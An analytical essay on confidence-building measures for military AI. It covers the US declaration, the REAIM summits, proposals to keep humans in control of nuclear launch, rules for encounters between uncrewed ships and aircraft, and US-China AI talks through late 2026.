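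The declaration also has no procedure for checking whether endorsers do what they promise. Kahn called it a first step and said that states still had to find a way to measure progress. She defended it by arguing that CBMs work in combination. The Cold War hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the advance notice of troop movements under the Helsinki accords each dealt with one part of the same problem. This is a good reason not to expect too much from any single measure, but it means the declaration's value depends on what follows it.

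Some follow-up took place on March 19 and 20, 2024, when the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states planned to continue in three working groups. The United States would share the job of chairing them with Canada, Austria, Portugal and Bahrain.

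### The second Trump administration

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this work stopped when the administration changed in 2025. The states that endorsed the declaration still have its text, and Horowitz still counted it among existing CBMs in 2026. But the United States no longer led the meetings through which those states might have developed it.

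In 2024 the United States backed a resolution on military AI that the hosts of the REAIM summits had brought to the UN General Assembly. In October 2025 it voted against the follow-up, which provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026 and did not limit any weapon. The administration said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology and over American forces. It also objected that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

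The REAIM summits show the same change. Each has ended with a non-binding document for governments to endorse. The summits are separate from the declaration, although the State Department launched it at the first one.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
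| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

Well under half of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its document. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that did, according to the trade publication Capacity. The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

Shortly after the summit, Horowitz and Kahn concluded in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States was "stepping back from leadership." They attributed the low number of endorsements partly to uncertainty among US allies, who were reluctant to sign statements that the great powers might oppose.

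Horowitz and Kahn, who had wanted Washington to lead five years earlier, now turned to the middle powers, pointing out that the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain had run the REAIM summits from the beginning. They suggested that these countries use REAIM for training and rules of the road, and take over some of the practical help that the declaration's members had been giving each other. They thought waiting for Washington to settle on a new approach would be a mistake. The middle powers can probably keep such work going, but they cannot make rules for encounters between American and Chinese forces.

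The administration has not given up on leadership in military AI itself. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, found that Trump and Biden both wanted to lead and feared falling behind China, but differed over how to lead. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulations, and it urges allies to use American AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism," and Just Security notes that its only limit on the use of AI is that the use be lawful.

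Horowitz and Kahn argued that the United States could have both military leadership and CBMs, and nothing in this record refutes them. The declaration did not require the United States to give up any weapons. But an administration that sees international rules mainly as obstacles can pursue military leadership without CBMs. The flexibility of CBMs made them more attainable than treaties, but it also made American leadership on them easy to reverse, because an administration can drop a voluntary commitment as easily as its predecessor made one.

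Directive 3000.09 may change next, because a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its procedures under the directive. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what the department would do to limit the danger to American and allied forces if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgment. On July 24, an article in Just Security described the update as still pending and argued that the directive needed tighter definitions but no overhaul.

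## Agreements with rivals on nuclear launch and autonomous encounters

An American administration can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own, but two of the measures proposed in 2021 do little unless rivals also accept them. One is a shared promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, which Kahn argued for in November 2022. The other is the autonomous incidents agreement, which Kahn argued for in June 2023.

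### A joint declaration on nuclear launch

Kahn proposed a joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers, presumably the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They would promise always to keep a human in the loop in nuclear command and control, with a person giving final confirmation before any launch. They would also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. Missiles would be exempt because people have to order their launch.

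The content was close to what Horowitz and Scharre had described in 2021. Kahn mainly added an argument that governments could agree to it. Every nuclear-armed state already relied on people to launch its weapons, so the first promise would only formalize existing practice. She noted that even the Soviet Perimeter system passed the decision to junior officers, who could choose not to fire. No country had yet built machine learning into its early warning, nuclear command or nuclear-armed craft, so none would lose a capability. The declaration would not be legally binding, and the five could revise it as the technology changed.

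The argument is weaker for the second promise. Kahn acknowledged that all the nuclear powers planned to rely more on uncrewed aircraft and submarines. She also noted that these craft have greater range and endurance and, unlike missiles, can turn back. The US Air Force had said that its new B-21 bomber would carry nuclear weapons only with a crew aboard, but Russia was still developing Status-6, now called Poseidon.

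Kahn thought the war in Ukraine had made the nuclear powers' shared interest in avoiding accidents clearer than ever. The war has also made agreements harder to reach. New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites the war as one of the main reasons.

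### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

The United States had made its own promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes the commitment to keep a "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the information on which a president would act, which presumably includes early warning. But the review is one government's policy, and a later administration can replace it.

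In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites it as evidence that all three have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Three of the five powers had therefore accepted the main principle of Kahn's declaration months before she proposed it.

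China followed in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," as quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026). The agreement covers less than either the American review or Kahn's proposal, because it does not mention the systems that warn of an attack or the craft that carry the weapons. It has no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later.

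The statement was still a real change, since China had rejected the nuclear passage at the Seoul REAIM summit two months earlier. China probably objected to the forum or the exact wording there, because it then accepted the principle in talks with the United States alone.

Horowitz's list of countries that have made such statements does not include Russia, so the declaration Kahn wanted still lacks one of its five signatories. The existing promises are also not very firm. Perry World House, the institute where Horowitz works, wrote in November 2026 that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

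Skeptics can also object that the promise deals with the least likely danger. A person who has to confirm a launch may depend on a machine to know whether an attack is happening, so an officer in Stanislav Petrov's position could be in the loop and still believe a false alarm. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

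This is a good argument for also training the officers, but not for dropping the promise. A person who trusts the machine too much might still notice an error, and that chance is lost if the system has no person in it. Horowitz and Kahn found in other research that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, which suggests that education can reduce the problem.

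### Which countries have reason to automate

Horowitz's main argument in a 2026 article is that whether a country keeps such a promise may depend on how secure it thinks its nuclear weapons are. AI could make nuclear forces faster or let uncrewed craft operate for longer, while making them somewhat less reliable. A government confident that it could retaliate after a first strike gains little from the extra speed, so it has less reason to accept the risk. A government without that confidence may accept it, which is also the reasoning behind a dead hand.

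Horowitz suggests that American confidence may be one reason senior US officials have shown so little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, which would fit its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. He presents this as a prediction to be tested against future evidence.

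AI could also weaken the confidence on which the argument depends. Drones and algorithms might let a country track its rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines, leaving the rival less sure that they would survive an attack. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives, and watching the oceans closely enough to find submarines would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

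If Horowitz is right, Kahn's declaration would be easiest to get from the countries that need it least, and the two countries he thinks might be most tempted to automate nuclear launch are not among her five powers. His argument also implies that the Golden Dome missile defenses Donald Trump announced in January 2025 could make Russia and China more willing to automate, because they would be less certain that they could retaliate. China's nuclear buildup, which worries the United States for other reasons, might make China less willing to do so.

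### Extending the rules for ships and aircraft

Kahn argued for an autonomous incidents agreement in Foreign Affairs. Existing military procedures are designed for people making decisions on the spot, or at least in real time, so governments have no established way to handle an accident caused by a machine or to decide who is responsible for it. She thought 2023 was a good time to negotiate because armed forces were already using AI in Ukraine, but the technology was still new enough for rules to shape it.

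Kahn also pointed to work by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, on model rules for uncrewed aircraft. This work shows that governments can write such rules, but not that rival armed forces will follow them. Civil aviation authorities all want aircraft to avoid each other, but a military sometimes wants to obstruct a rival's aircraft.

On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter over the Black Sea dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, then hit it. The drone crashed in international waters. The Reaper is remotely piloted, so the collision was not caused by software misjudging an encounter. But Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, noted that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

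Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy captain who served in submarines, concluded in a longer study for CNAS that CBMs probably would not have prevented the collision, because such agreements cannot stop a state that wants to violate them.

He found similar gaps in the agreements between the United States and China:

- The 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It tells commanders not to shine lasers at people, but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its communications.
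- A 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft is ambiguous about how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions.
- The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which many Pacific navies use, also leaves out uncrewed vessels and gives no way to communicate with them.

Shugart proposed closing these gaps in stages. The United States could first declare, preferably with allies, that it would apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft. It could then negotiate small amendments with China to the same effect. A more ambitious agreement could follow that would set radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, create a way to announce that one has "gone rogue," and ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines. Either side could suspend the rules at any time, except for the nuclear ban.

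He wanted the rules to cover things the other side can check, such as where a vessel is, how it moves and what lights it shows. He listed whether a craft carries nuclear weapons as hard to verify, so the one rule that neither side could suspend would be among the hardest to enforce.

### Do the rivals want the same thing?

Shugart found that successful CBMs have been rare. Negotiations can use up trust instead of building it, and governments often keep only the parts of an agreement that suit them. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Chinese warships came dangerously close to American ones in 2018 and 2023, despite the agreements of 1998 and 2014. In a crisis, a violation might give the other side an excuse to escalate.

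CBMs are supposed to work because both sides want encounters to be safe, but the Chinese incidents raise a more basic doubt about whether China does. According to Shugart, Chinese officials seem to regard military communication links as a reward for better American behavior, and deliberately make encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near China. If China benefits from the danger, it would lose something by agreeing to remove it.

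But a government can want its rival to fear an accident and still want to avoid war. Shugart points out that Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding accidental war. An official Chinese paper from 2021, quoted by Lonergan, warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation." Zhou Bo's 2020 call for CBMs suggests that at least some Chinese officers saw a use for them.

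A misunderstanding could also have very serious consequences. Modern naval warfare favors whoever fires first, so a fleet that believes it is under attack has a strong reason to fire quickly. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, bad weather and false radar returns helped convince American forces that Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked them. The attack almost certainly never happened, but the belief that it had helped draw the United States into war, although officials in Washington also misled Congress about it. Supporters of CBMs can add that the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions, though it did not end them.

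American officials usually see CBMs as a way to create trust, while China tends to want trust first. China suspects that inspections favor the stronger side, and it prefers verification by many countries to verification by the United States alone. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea may offer a way around these differences, since regional navies developed it together before the United States and China used it in their own agreements.

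An agreement about malfunctions therefore looks easier to reach than one about harassment. China could warn the United States that it had lost control of an uncrewed ship without giving up any of its ability to pressure American crews. It would give up more by promising not to block or jam American drones.

Both countries may also want to keep the option of attacking each other's drones. Shugart notes that a government can show resolve by destroying an uncrewed craft without killing anyone, which may make it easier for the other side to back down. The United States lost an aircraft but no lives in Russia's collision with the Reaper. Rules that protected drones as strictly as crewed aircraft might remove this option, though Shugart's crisis simulations suggested that governments might ignore such rules in a crisis anyway. He still thought the rules could help in calmer times by making a crisis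 less likely.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The Trump administration voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2025 but was willing to discuss AI directly with China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. That month, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

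Xi then visited the White House and told Trump that both countries should maintain human control over AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). After the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that the White House's uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," or SI.

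Lonergan classes these steps as CBMs, not arms control, and notes that they have no means of verification. The channel resembles the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre included in their incidents agreement. But its stated purpose is to report serious incidents involving each country's AI models, and neither government has said that the channel covers encounters between ships or aircraft. Shortly before the dialogue's next planned session in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether that session took place.

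Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than the Biden-Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes a narrower remark by Bessent, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." A patrol by an uncrewed ship might not count as a major action, even though a shot from the ship could start one. Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and more than a week later neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

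Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, which gave three of Kahn's five powers a chance to make a joint promise about nuclear launch. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the three leaders said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, human control or uncrewed craft. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders set no date for the dialogue, and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two.

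Perry World House nevertheless sees AI as one of the more promising subjects for nuclear diplomacy, because governments worried about AI may cooperate on it even while traditional arms control is failing. It also thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to write rules for a fast-changing technology, since armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it.

As of early December 2026, neither of Kahn's proposals appears to have become an agreement. The nuclear proposal is closer, because four of the five powers have accepted human control of launch decisions in some form, though not jointly. The ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed craft has made no visible progress. For encounters at sea and in the air, Horowitz suggested in his 2026 article that an autonomous incidents agreement could build on the existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.
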